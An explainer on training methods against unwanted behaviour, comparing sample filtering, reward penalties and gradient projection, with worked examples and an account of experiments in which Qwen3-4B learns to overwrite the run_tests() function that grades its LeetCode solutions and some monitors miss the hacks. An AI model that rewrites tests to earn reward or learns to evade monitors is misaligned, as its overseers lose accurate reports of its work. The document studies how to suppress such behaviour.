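# Removing Unwanted Behaviour in Training: Projecting Gradients or Discarding Flagged Samples

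## How discarding a sample differs from removing part of its gradient

Sample filtering and gradient projection both aim to keep a machine-learning model from learning unwanted behaviour from its training data. They differ in how they treat a training example that is both useful and harmful. Suppose a language model is learning to program and earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests. Some of its answers will earn the reward by rewriting the tests, which is a form of reward hacking, or scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. Such an answer may still contain a good deal of sound code. Filtering discards the whole answer, while projection keeps it and removes only the part of its gradient that would strengthen the cheating.

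Despite these advantages, projection has a drawback, and we can easily calculate its size by hand.

### Gradients, batches and monitors

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program measures how badly the model does on an example (the loss) and computes a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter showing how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Moving the parameters in the opposite direction lowers the loss. From here on, "gradient" means this list with its signs flipped, so an example's gradient points in the direction that example would move the model.

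Training software usually averages the gradients from a batch of samples and uses the result to adjust every parameter slightly, which is called an update. Each sample contributes a separate term to the average, so a developer can shrink, reverse or delete one sample's gradient without recomputing the others. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) expresses several training methods, from plain imitation to reinforcement learning, in one formula that multiplies each sample's gradient by a coefficient and adds up the results. The methods differ in where the samples come from and how they set the coefficient.

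To treat bad samples differently, a developer first needs a monitor to find them. The monitor may be a keyword rule, a second language model acting as judge, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor as a function that outputs 1 when it detects the unwanted behaviour and 0 otherwise, and notes that a 0 does not mean the sample is clean. A clean sample that gets a 1 is a false positive, and a bad sample that gets a 0 is a false negative. False negatives need not be random, since the monitors in that paper never flag a recognisable kind of bad sample.

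Even with a low false positive rate, most of the answers a filter discards may be good when cheating is rare, as it is early in training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets its monitors to false positive rates of 5% for a probe and 3.5% for a judge model. If 10 of 1,000 answers involve cheating, a monitor that catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag about 58 answers, of which about 50 involve no cheating.

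### Filtering, penalty and projection

Sample filtering, which some reinforcement learning papers call screening, gives every flagged sample a coefficient of zero, so these samples have no influence, good or bad, on the update.

A penalty keeps the sample but lowers its reward, so training discourages whatever the sample did. The penalty can be a fixed amount for any sample the monitor scores above a threshold, or it can grow with the score. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* ranks these penalties and screening by how much information about the monitor reaches the model. The graded penalty reveals the most and screening the least. This matters because a model under strong pressure from a monitor can learn to evade it.

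Gradient projection works on the arrow itself. Let g be a gradient and h a vector of length one along the unwanted direction, meaning the direction in parameter space along which an update strengthens the unwanted behaviour. The dot product g·h (multiply matching entries, then add) measures how far g points along h. Projection subtracts exactly that much:

g' = g − (g·h)h

Since h has length one, g'·h = g·h − g·h = 0, so a small step along g' does not move the model towards or away from the behaviour. If the behaviour occupies several directions, the subtraction is repeated for each of a set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors.

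The formula has several variants. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, applied it between tasks whose gradients conflict. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, take h from safety training, so that it marks a direction to protect, and subtract only when the user's gradient points against it. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) instead estimates a set of trusted directions and discards the part of the gradient that lies outside them. A related method, gradient routing, leaves the gradient intact but limits which parameters it can change.

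A penalty can train away a behaviour the model already has, whereas projection only stops the update from adding to it. For some purposes, this limit is deliberate. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that a pretrained model may use the same internal feature for legitimate work, so the aim should be to block new reliance on the feature and leave its existing content alone.

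### GRPO and LoRA in outline

Many of the reinforcement learning experiments in this area use GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

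Training then makes answers with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. For example, suppose a model gives four answers to a coding problem: an honest solution and a hack, which each get reward 1, and two failures, which each get reward 0. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so GRPO reinforces the hack as strongly as the honest solution.

Discarding the hack and recomputing the advantages gives the honest solution about +1.41 and each failure about −0.71. Setting the hack's coefficient to zero without recomputing leaves the other advantages at +1, −1 and −1, so the negative advantages outweigh the positive one. Ward and colleagues avoid this imbalance by leaving flagged answers out of the mean. Subtracting a penalty of 1 from the hack's reward makes the group's rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives the hack an advantage of −0.58, the same as an honest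 failure.

If the problem is harder and all three honest attempts fail, only the hack scores. Filtering out the hack leaves rewards of 0, 0 and 0. Each reward equals the mean, so the prompt contributes no gradient. This is signal starvation. A penalty of exactly 1 also causes it, because it lowers the hack's reward to 0. A larger penalty restores a gradient, but that gradient trains the model to prefer failing honestly to cheating and contains no information about how to solve the problem.

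A group of answers can also produce no gradient when there is no monitor. This happens when every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these silent groups. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of 16 independent answers is all wrong about 44% of the time. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, replaces such groups by sampling further prompts until the batch is full. That keeps the batch at its intended size, but the model still learns nothing from prompts it never solves. The other remedy is to sample more answers to the same prompt. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that at a success rate of 10%, it takes about 10 answers on average to get both a success and a failure. The same formula gives about 100 answers at a success rate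 of 1%. A filter that removes a prompt's only rewarded answers increases the number needed.

*DAPO* also includes a small comparison of penalties with filtering, though it concerns overlong answers rather than misbehaviour. The baseline penalised answers that exceeded the length limit, including soundly reasoned ones, and scored 30 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Filtering those answers out by masking their loss raised the score to 36. A gentler penalty that grew with length, added later on top of another change, raised the score from 38 to 41. So the harm came from penalising good reasoning along with bad, and a milder penalty did not prevent improvement.

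LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a way to fine-tune a model by training far fewer parameters. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each original weight matrix W and train only an addition to it, so the model computes with W + BA. If W is d by k, then B is d by r and A is r by k, with the rank r much smaller than d or k. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, this means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA is attractive for projection because B and A contain everything fine-tuning has added, which makes a dominant direction easier to look for.

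### An example in two dimensions

Real gradients have millions of entries or more. Two are enough to show the trade-off. Let the first number be movement towards the intended task and the second be movement towards the unwanted behaviour, and take a batch of four samples:

- (1, 0), not flagged
- (1, 0.5), not flagged
- (2, 3), flagged
- (0.2, 2), flagged

The second sample contains some of the unwanted behaviour, but the monitor missed it. The third is difficult to handle because it has both the most unwanted and the most useful content in the batch.

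| Treatment | Task | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of all four | 1.05 | 1.375 |
| Filtering, averaged over the two left | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Filtering, divided by the original four | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Flagged gradients reversed, as a crude penalty | −0.05 | −1.125 |
| Exact projection of the mean | 1.05 | 0 |
| Exact projection of flagged samples only | 1.05 | 0.125 |
| Projection, direction tilted 10° towards the task | 0.78 | −0.14 |
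| Projection, direction tilted 10° away from the task | 1.25 | 0.22 |

The two filtering rows point in the same direction and differ only in length. Filtering appears to lose 5% of the task progress if the gradients are averaged over the two remaining samples, and 52% if their sum is divided by the original four. Averaging over two samples keeps the step long but makes it noisier. Adam, the optimiser behind most language-model training, blurs the distinction because it divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of that parameter's gradient size. The shorter step therefore largely regains its length if the flagged share stays steady, but heavily flagged batches count for less if the share varies a lot between batches.

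Filtering lets some of the unwanted push through here because the monitor missed a sample. If the monitor had also missed (2, 3), the mean of the three remaining samples would be (1.33, 1.17), and most of the unwanted push would remain. Exact projection of the whole mean does not depend on the labels, so it removes the unwanted part of flagged and unflagged samples alike. If the developer projects only the flagged samples, the missed 0.5 gets through, as it does under filtering.

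Projection keeps the task content of the flagged samples, which discarding them would lose. That content is 2.2 of the batch's total of 4.2, and nearly all of it comes from the sample (2, 3). If every flagged sample looked like (0.2, 2), a hack with hardly any task content, projection would keep little that discarding loses.

### When the direction is wrong

Projection is exact only if the unwanted direction is known exactly, and nobody knows it exactly. If the estimate is tilted 10 degrees towards the task direction, the subtraction also removes useful signal. Task progress falls from 1.05 to 0.78, and the update pushes slightly against the unwanted behaviour. If the estimate is tilted 10 degrees the other way, 0.22 of the unwanted push remains, close to the 0.25 that filtering left. Task progress rises to 1.25 because the subtracted vector points partly backwards along the task direction.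 A developer who watched only the task score would therefore prefer the version that leaves in some of the unwanted push.

With more than two dimensions, the estimate can also be wrong in a direction unrelated to both task and behaviour. If it is off by 10 degrees in such a direction, projection leaves the task figure at 1.05 and only about 0.04 of the unwanted push, but adds a movement of about 0.24 along the irrelevant direction. Random error in the estimate does fairly little harm compared with error that leans towards the task.

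Averaging the flagged samples, a natural way to estimate the unwanted direction, tilts the estimate towards the task because those samples contain task work too. In the example, their average is (1.1, 2.5), which is almost 24 degrees off. Projecting out this direction leaves (0.37, −0.16), a loss of nearly two thirds of the task progress. Unflagged samples are needed to isolate what the flagged ones have in common beyond the task. Subtracting the unflagged average from the flagged average gives (0.1, 2.25), which is less than 3 degrees off, and projecting out that direction leaves (0.99, −0.04).

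So far the true directions have been perpendicular. Suppose instead that they meet at an angle θ, because learning the task and learning the behaviour call for partly the same changes to the model. Let t and h be unit vectors along the task and the unwanted behaviour, so that t·h = cos θ. Projecting t gives t − (cos θ)h, and the progress this makes on the task is

t · (t − (cos θ)h) = 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ

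The projected step keeps all of the progress when the gradient is at 90 degrees to the removed direction, 75% at 60 degrees, and only 25% at 30 degrees. Even a perfect monitor would not reduce this loss, because it does not come from estimation error. A longer step can recover some of it, but it also magnifies everything else in the update.

Measured gradients can be close to perpendicular. Yi and colleagues compared the gradient of a user's fine-tuning data with a safety gradient and found cosines from 0.02, for clean data, to −0.16, when all the data was malicious. At a cosine of −0.16, sin²θ is about 0.97, so removing the shared direction leaves about 97% of the gradient's squared length. This suggests that projection would interfere little with learning the task, but it also means that most of a wholly malicious gradient would remain. Only an experiment can show whether the 3% removed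 is the part that produces the unwanted behaviour.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues reach a similar bound with a different argument. They assume that each sample's gradient is the sum of a task part and an unwanted part, and they present this split as a modelling assumption. They also assume that the unwanted part points the same way in every sample and that the task part spreads over r directions of roughly equal strength. Removing one direction then takes away at most a fraction of the task part on the order of 1/√r, so the loss is small for a varied task but could be large for a narrow one. They also note that with Adam a projected gradient does not give an exactly projected update, because the optimiser rescales the entries and carries over momentum from earlier steps.

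### What each method requires

Filtering requires only a label for each sample. The developer does not need to know how the parameters represent the behaviour, or whether it has a single direction. If the labels are correct, filtering works even on behaviours that no projection can isolate. But it must keep or discard each sample whole. In the datasets that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues use to study misalignment, every example carries the unwanted trait, so a perfect filter would discard the whole training set.

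Projection requires a direction, which can be obtained in several ways. Yi and colleagues compute theirs from 100 trusted safety examples. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* uses a short warm-up on clean data. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tune once with no protection, take the strongest direction in the resulting LoRA update, and train again from the start with that direction blocked. This last method needs no labels, but it assumes that the unwanted behaviour was the strongest thing the model learned. However it is obtained, a direction that is accurate at the start of training may become less accurate as the model's parameters change.

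### Three questions for every case

Capability retention is how much of the intended skill the model keeps or gains despite the intervention. In a fair test, cheating cannot raise the score. The most informative comparison is with a model trained on clean data, because a model trained without the intervention may have learned less of the task while learning to cheat.

When flagged samples are discarded, a model may improve on easy problems while the hard ones, where only cheating earned reward, contribute no gradient throughout training. An average score can hide this, so it is worth checking which tasks lost their samples and whether anything replaced them.

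Leakage is the unwanted behaviour that the model learns anyway or that returns later. Counting only what the monitor flags will understate it, because the monitor won't flag a model that has learned to misbehave only in ways it misses. Leakage has to be measured with a better test that was not used in training.

Answers to these questions seldom come from a single experiment. Yi and colleagues compare projection with ordinary fine-tuning and four other defences, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare it with methods that edit the model's activations. Neither comparison includes filtering.

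## Projection between conflicting tasks: PCGrad

Researchers first used gradient projection to help one network learn several tasks, all of them wanted. Methods for removing unwanted behaviour use the same formula. Researchers dispute whether projection achieves anything that well-chosen loss weights would not, and that dispute applies to these methods too.

### Protecting earlier tasks

A network that trains on one task and then on another tends to forget the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) kept a small memory of examples from earlier tasks. At each step, A-GEM computes the gradient of the new data and a reference gradient from a random batch of the memory. If their dot product is negative, the new step would make the model worse on the remembered batch, so A-GEM subtracts the new gradient's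 component along the reference gradient. Otherwise it leaves the new gradient unchanged, so training on the new task can also improve performance on the old ones. An earlier method, GEM, had a separate constraint for each old task, while A-GEM constrains only their average. GEM protects the worst-hit task better, but A-GEM is orders of magnitude faster.

Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, project at every step, whatever the sign of the dot product. For each remembered example, they store the gradient of the model's output (its score for the correct class), and they remove from every later gradient its components along the stored directions. They use outputs because the loss gradient is close to zero for an example the model already fits well, so it gives little information about what to protect. The sign does not matter because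 moving either way along an output gradient changes the old prediction.

Orthogonal gradient descent and A-GEM performed about equally well overall. In one test, a network learned five versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Its final accuracy on the first version was 60.6% with ordinary training, 79.5% with orthogonal gradient descent and 85.5% with A-GEM, compared with 93.2% for a network trained on all the versions together. On the second version, orthogonal gradient descent did slightly better than A-GEM.

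Orthogonal gradient descent stores directions computed at the end of the old task, and these become less accurate as the parameters change. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates made its results worse. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that the method resists forgetting, but only in a theoretical regime where the output gradients stay nearly constant during training. Storage is also a problem, because memory grows with the number of stored gradients times the number of parameters (*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, 2026). At two bytes per entry, 200 gradients of a 3-billion-parameter model would take 1.2 terabytes.

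### How PCGrad works

Yu and colleagues applied projection to tasks that a network learns at the same time. Their method, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), repeats the following at every training step:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each task over the parameters the tasks share.
2. Take one task's gradient, gᵢ, and go through the other tasks in random order. Whenever gᵢ·gⱼ is negative, replace gᵢ with gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ / |gⱼ|²)gⱼ. Otherwise leave it unchanged.
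3. Do this for every task, always projecting against the others' original gradients, and add up the results.

Suppose task 1 has the gradient (1, 0) and task 2 has (−2, 2). Their dot product is −2, so they conflict, and following their plain sum, (−1, 2), would make task 1 worse. PCGrad changes the gradients to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 2), whose sum is (0.5, 2.5). For a small step, the reduction in each task's loss is approximately proportional to the dot product of the summed gradient and that task's original gradient. PCGrad raises this value from −1 to 0.5 for task 1 and lowers it from 6 to 4 for task 2.

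Task 2 still makes 8 times as much progress as task 1. Its gradient is about 2.8 times as long, and the ratio of progress is the square of the ratio of lengths. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), a paper on neural networks that solve physical equations, derives this quadratic dependence for any two conflicting gradients. Rescaling the projected gradients to equal length makes the dependence linear.

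With three or more tasks, projecting against one gradient can bring back a conflict with another, so the result depends on the order of the projections. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) objects that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. It also notes that random ordering matters a lot in practice, which suggests that removing the conflicting part may not always be right.

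### When conflict does harm

Yu and colleagues argue that conflict alone is harmless, since the average gradient still points towards a lower total loss. They expect harm when the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the loss curves sharply upward along the update. The longer gradient then dominates the average, and the curvature makes the update lower the dominant task's loss less than the gradient predicts and raise the other task's loss more.

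They prove two theorems, both for two tasks. Let L be a bound on how fast the gradient of the total loss can change. If both losses are convex (bowl-shaped) and the step size is at most 1/L, PCGrad converges either to the optimum or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposite and projection leaves nothing. The other theorem drops convexity and gives conditions under which one PCGrad update ends at a total loss no higher than an ordinary update would. The curvature must be high, and the cosine between the gradients must satisfy

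cos φ ≤ −2|g₁||g₂| / (|g₁|² + |g₂|²)

which is easier to meet when the lengths differ greatly. The step must also be large. The stated bound works out to at least 2/L, so the two theorems never apply at the same step size. The second one describes training with steps long enough to overshoot.

In the reported experiments on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, PCGrad learned all 10 tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of the 50 in the larger one. An ordinary shared policy learned fewer than half in each. Separate policies for each task eventually matched PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger. On an image-classification problem split into 20 tasks, PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, against 67.7% for independent networks, and adding it to a stronger architecture raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%.

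### From two wanted tasks to one unwanted behaviour

PCGrad treats all tasks equally. It may alter any of their gradients, and it includes all of them in the final sum. A developer who wants to remove a behaviour has to leave the unwanted gradient out of the sum, because adding it would train the behaviour. The developer also has to reverse the sign of the conflict test. PCGrad alters a gradient only when its dot product with another task's gradient is negative, so it would not change the training gradients that strengthen the unwanted behaviour, which have a positive dot product with the unwanted direction.

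| Method | Projects against | When | Gradient it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | Average loss gradient of remembered examples | Dot product negative | New task's |
| Orthogonal gradient descent | Output gradients of remembered examples | Always | New task's |
| PCGrad | Other tasks' current loss gradients | Dot product negative | Every task's |
| Removing a behaviour | Unwanted direction | Always, or when the dot product is positive | Training data's |

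The choice in the last row affects the update. Suppose two samples have gradients (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), where the second number is movement towards the unwanted behaviour. Those second components cancel, so projecting both gradients leaves the mean at (1, 0). Projecting only the one with the positive dot product gives a mean of (1, −0.25), so the update pushes against the behaviour, like a mild penalty. That may be welcome, but it is not the neutral operation that the formula suggests.

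Yi and colleagues can keep the original test because they want to protect the direction of their safety gradient. *GTA* (2025), which trains a language model on supervised and reinforcement learning losses together, uses only PCGrad's conflict test. When the two gradients conflict, it keeps the reinforcement learning gradient and drops the supervised one, which makes it closer to filtering. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) also argues against treating forgetting and retaining as equal tasks.

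### Whether tuned weights do as well

In the two-task example, PCGrad's step (0.5, 2.5) is exactly 3 times the first gradient plus 1.25 times the second. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) prove in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that PCGrad always multiplies each task's gradient by a weight of at least 1 and adds the results. The weights change from step to step and, with more than two tasks, are partly random. So the dispute is over whether these changing weights work better than good fixed ones.

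Kurin and colleagues tested the simplest alternative, adding up the losses with equal weights. They combined it with standard techniques from single-task training, such as dropout, weight decay and early stopping, and also tuned the regularisation of the specialised methods. On CelebA, where a network predicts 40 attributes of celebrity faces, the plain sum scored 90.90% and PCGrad 90.93%, but PCGrad took about 35 times as long per pass through the data. On the 50-task Meta-World set, PCGrad's average was slightly but not significantly higher, and a run took 9 days instead of 15 hours. Kurin and colleagues believe the plain sum did so badly in Yu and colleagues' robot experiments because those runs did not normalise rewards across tasks.

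In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) varied the weight given to each task. For each language pair, they trained 54 small models to translate English into both languages, one for each combination of nine data mixtures and six learning rates. The results traced a curve of the best available trade-offs between the two languages. For French and Chinese, PCGrad and the other specialised methods all fell on this curve, and in most runs the task weights they implied barely changed. For French and Romanian, where Romanian had far less data, a well-chosen fixed mixture beat all of these methods on test data.

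Their study also shows how easily a method can seem better without being better. On CelebA they measured test errors of 9.23% for weighted sums and 9.35% for PCGrad, while four earlier papers had reported errors from 8.69% to 10.01% for PCGrad alone. In the translation experiments, a coarse search over learning rates changed the results 6 to 7 times as much as changing the random seed did. A new method can therefore look better because the learning rates tried for the older method happened to miss the good ones, and repeating the run with more seeds would not reveal the problem.

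The best reply to this criticism is theoretical. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proves that in two-layer linear networks with fewer hidden units than tasks, weighted sums of the task losses generally cannot reach every optimal trade-off, and are especially likely to miss the balanced ones. But if the network is wide enough to fit every task at once, any set of positive weights reaches the optimum. Specialised methods therefore have more room to improve on weighted sums in small models than in large ones.

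Another reply is practical: someone has to find the weights. Xin and colleagues concede that their grid search takes a prohibitive amount of compute, and that amount rises steeply with the number of tasks. As a compromise, *AutoScale* (2025) uses measures of gradient conflict and relative gradient size to guide the choice of weights. Kurin and colleagues do not rule out settings where the plain sum falls short.

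### Retests on language models

Xin and colleagues did not settle the question for reinforcement learning, and the closest retest on language models, Lu and Jiang's *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), does not include PCGrad. It used reinforcement learning to make models accurate, concise and clear on mathematics problems, and compared nine existing ways of combining the three objectives. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, every method that produced any learning improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy, but on Qwen3-1.7B-Base only the fixed weighted sum did so. This is some evidence against fixed weights, although the results clearly depended heavily on the model.

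Lu and Jiang also found this interference where the gradients did not strongly conflict, so a method that only acts on conflicting gradients would have had little to remove. Their explanation is that an objective improves when answers with a higher combined reward also tend to get a higher reward on that objective. Their method raises an objective's weight when this link becomes too weak. It reached a final accuracy of 0.435, compared with 0.358 for fixed weights.

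Other work suggests that PCGrad may often change the gradients very little. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) tested PCGrad on a model that both interprets and generates images, using direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs). The two tasks' gradients were almost perpendicular, so PCGrad reduced to plain averaging, and all the methods scored within 0.2 points of one another on a measure of how well images match their captions. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) finds much larger interference between tasks in supervised fine-tuning than in GRPO. *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection* (2026) gives a more favourable result for projection. It argues that LoRA's low rank makes conflict worse, and reports that, on language-understanding tasks, projection offers a middle ground between the efficiency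 of joint training and the performance of separate fine-tuning.

PCGrad is hard to use on many tasks because of the memory and computation it needs. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) estimates that training a 3-billion-parameter model on 136 tasks with PCGrad would require 9,180 pairwise projections per step, about 816 gigabytes for the gradients, and more than 17 days per pass through the data. Removing one behaviour takes far less memory and computation, because it requires storing only one direction and computing one dot product per gradient.

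The weighted-sum criticism still applies to removal when the unwanted direction is the current gradient of some loss. Subtracting (g·h)h then amounts to giving that loss a negative weight and resetting the weight at every step so that the update has no component along h. A developer could use a fixed weight instead, so anyone claiming that projection preserves more capability should compare it with a range of fixed weights, plotting capability against leakage. Filtering should be tested the same way, since a flagged sample can be given any weight between 0 and 1 instead of being discarded.

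Unlike projection, a fixed weight can overcorrect when the batch changes. In the four-sample batch of the previous section, cancelling the unwanted push required subtracting 1.375. If the next batch contained only the two unflagged samples, whose mean unwanted push is 0.25, the same subtraction would drive the model away from the behaviour by 1.125, while projection would subtract only 0.25. The multi-task experiments cannot show how much this matters, because every task in them was wanted, so there was no leakage to measure.

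## Discarding reward-hacking answers in a coding environment

Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda built a coding environment in which a model can earn full reward by replacing the tests that grade its work. In December 2025 they used it to compare penalties with screening (sample filtering), running each setting with three random seeds. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* continues the work with ten seeds, and its latest version dates from November 2026. Neither round includes gradient projection, so the results show the drawbacks of discarding answers and what it misses, but not whether projection would do better.

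### The loophole

The model is Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model with 4 billion parameters, and the tasks are 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. Wong, Engels and Nanda left out the problems that the model already solved in all 16 attempts. Before training, it solved the rest about 20% of the time. Each prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model writes its own run_tests(), that function replaces the real one, though nothing in the prompt hints at this.

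An answer earns 3 points for passing whichever tests run and 0.5 for code that compiles. A wrong answer therefore usually gets 0.5, while a correct answer and a successful hack each get 3.5. An answer counts as a hack if it passes the model's own tests and fails the real ones.

Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. Training used GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt. Without a monitor, the model found the loophole in every run, after roughly 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, it hacked in 79% of its answers to test problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. The test prompts used other names for the evaluation function, so the model had not just memorised one name. Wong, Engels and Nanda measured coding skill separately, with the loophole closed, so that cheating could not raise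 the score.

### Penalty and screening with five monitors

The penalty took 3 points from every flagged answer, which cancels the reward for passing the tests. Screening dropped flagged answers from the update. Each method ran with five monitors:

- the environment's own labels, which are always right
- the same labels with some flipped at random, for an accuracy of 90%
- the same again, for an accuracy of 70%
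- a probe trained on answers from models that had already learned to hack in this environment
- a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with instructions that described overwriting the tests

With perfect labels, both methods nearly eliminated hacking, which ended at about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. Both sets of models also coded better on average than models trained with no loophole, which surprised Wong, Engels and Nanda. They suggest that something like test overwriting may go undetected even in the environment without the loophole, or that hacking is associated with poor reasoning in general.

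When monitors were imperfect, screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalised models at the same monitor accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). This is probably because the two methods handle false positives differently. GRPO gives each answer a single score, so a mistaken penalty discourages everything in the answer, including sound code, while mistaken screening only removes the answer from training.

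However, leakage was more common with screening than with the penalty. Of the 15 runs per method (five monitors with three seeds each), four screening runs and one penalty run ended with hacking above 20%. With the probe, this happened in one of the three screening runs and none of the penalty runs. With the judge, it happened in two of the three screening runs. The judge was only about 50% accurate during training, but it still caught 85 to 95% of hacks, which gave some protection when it was used as a penalty. These counts are small. If both methods were equally prone to leakage, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur about a third of the time.

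Hacking broke out in only one penalty run, which used the 90% monitor. A hack in that run received a reward of 0.5 the nine times out of ten it was caught and 3.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. An honest failure received only 0.5, so the model still had an incentive to hack. If the monitor catches a share r of hacks and the penalty is P, a hack's average reward is 3.5 − rP, which is below 0.5 only when P is greater than 3/r. The penalty would need to exceed 3.33 for a monitor that catches 90% of hacks, and 6 for one that catches half. Wong, Engels and Nanda suggest a penalty of 4 for the run that failed, but warn that a larger penalty also does more damage to honest answers flagged by mistake.

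Screening has no such setting to adjust. It discards the hacks the monitor flags, and any hack the monitor misses reaches the update with its full reward of 3.5. A better monitor misses fewer hacks but doesn't reduce the reward for those it misses.

### One hard prompt

Suppose the model gives 16 answers to a hard problem. Fourteen are honest failures with a reward of 0.5, and two are hacks with a reward of 3.5. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.992, so each hack has an advantage of (3.5 − 0.875) / 0.992 = +2.65, and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. The table gives the advantages under different treatments.

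| Treatment | Unflagged hack | Flagged hack | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | +2.65 | – | −0.38 |
| Screening, both hacks caught | – | dropped | 0 |
| Penalty of 3, both caught | – | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 4, both caught | – | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| Screening, one missed | +3.74 | dropped | −0.27 |
| Penalty of 3, one missed | +3.87 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Penalty of 4, one missed | +3.68 | −1.44 | −0.16 |

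When the monitor catches both hacks, screening leaves the prompt with no training signal. A penalty of 3 has the same effect because it equals the correctness reward. Any larger penalty exactly reverses the original advantages, and how much larger makes no difference in this group because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

If the monitor misses one of the two hacks, that hack gets a larger advantage than it would with no monitor, because it is now the only rewarded answer in the group. Screening lowers the total advantage on hacks from 5.29 to 3.74, a reduction of less than a third, even though the monitor caught half the hacks. With a penalty of 4, the caught hack gets a negative advantage, and the total falls to 2.24.

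After screening, a group can also produce a gradient that is of little use. If one of the 14 failures doesn't compile, it gets 0 instead of 0.5, so the rewards differ and the prompt produces a gradient again. That gradient trains the model to write valid Python, which it nearly always does already.

Screening is not the only cause of the missing training signal, since a problem that the model never solves teaches nothing in a clean environment either. But hacking leaves fewer honest attempts. At a success rate of 5%, 16 honest attempts include at least one success 56% of the time, compared with 51% for 14 attempts and 19% for 4. The loss of signal is therefore mild while hacks are rare, and severe once the model hacks in most of its answers. When an honest success does occur, screening increases its advantage. With one success, two hacks and 13 failures, removing the hacks raises the success's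 advantage from 2.08 to 3.61.

Wong, Engels and Nanda report coding scores averaged over the test problems, so it is unclear whether the screened models fell behind on the hardest ones. Projection would keep part of the gradient from the two hacks, and gradient routing would send that gradient to parameters that the developer later deletes. Neither would necessarily teach the model to solve the problem.

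Filtering before reinforcement learning avoids the blanks, because it removes nothing from the GRPO groups. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, starts with supervised fine-tuning on examples, some of which contain hacks. Removing those examples kept hacking near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed, and the true reward settled at about 0.78. Penalties during reinforcement learning also preserved performance on the real task. Filtering the examples works when the model learns to hack from them. Qwen3-4B almost never hacked before reinforcement learning and found the LeetCode loophole during it, so there was no earlier dataset to clean.

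### When the filter discards too much

Some of the December breakouts followed a pattern that Wong, Engels and Nanda call over-screening. The monitor flags a large share of honest answers, the batch shrinks, and each hack the monitor missed makes up a larger fraction of the remaining answers.

For example, a batch of 256 answers might contain 50 correct solutions, 20 hacks and 186 failures, with a monitor that catches 16 of the hacks. If the monitor also wrongly flags 5% of the honest answers, about 48 correct solutions remain, and the four missed hacks make up 8% of the remaining well-rewarded answers. If it wrongly flags half of the honest answers, 25 correct solutions remain and the hacks make up 14%. If it wrongly flags 90%, only five remain and the hacks make up 44%, even though the monitor still catches 16 of the 20 hacks. Wrong flags also remove the only correct answer to some prompts,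 and if the monitor missed a hack in the same group, the update then reinforces only the hack.

In one run with the probe, screening removed more than half of all answers before hacking took over. In a run with the judge, it eventually flagged nearly every answer, and hacks soon made up almost all the answers it did not flag. Wong, Engels and Nanda saw each kind of failure in only one or two runs, so they cannot say how common each is.

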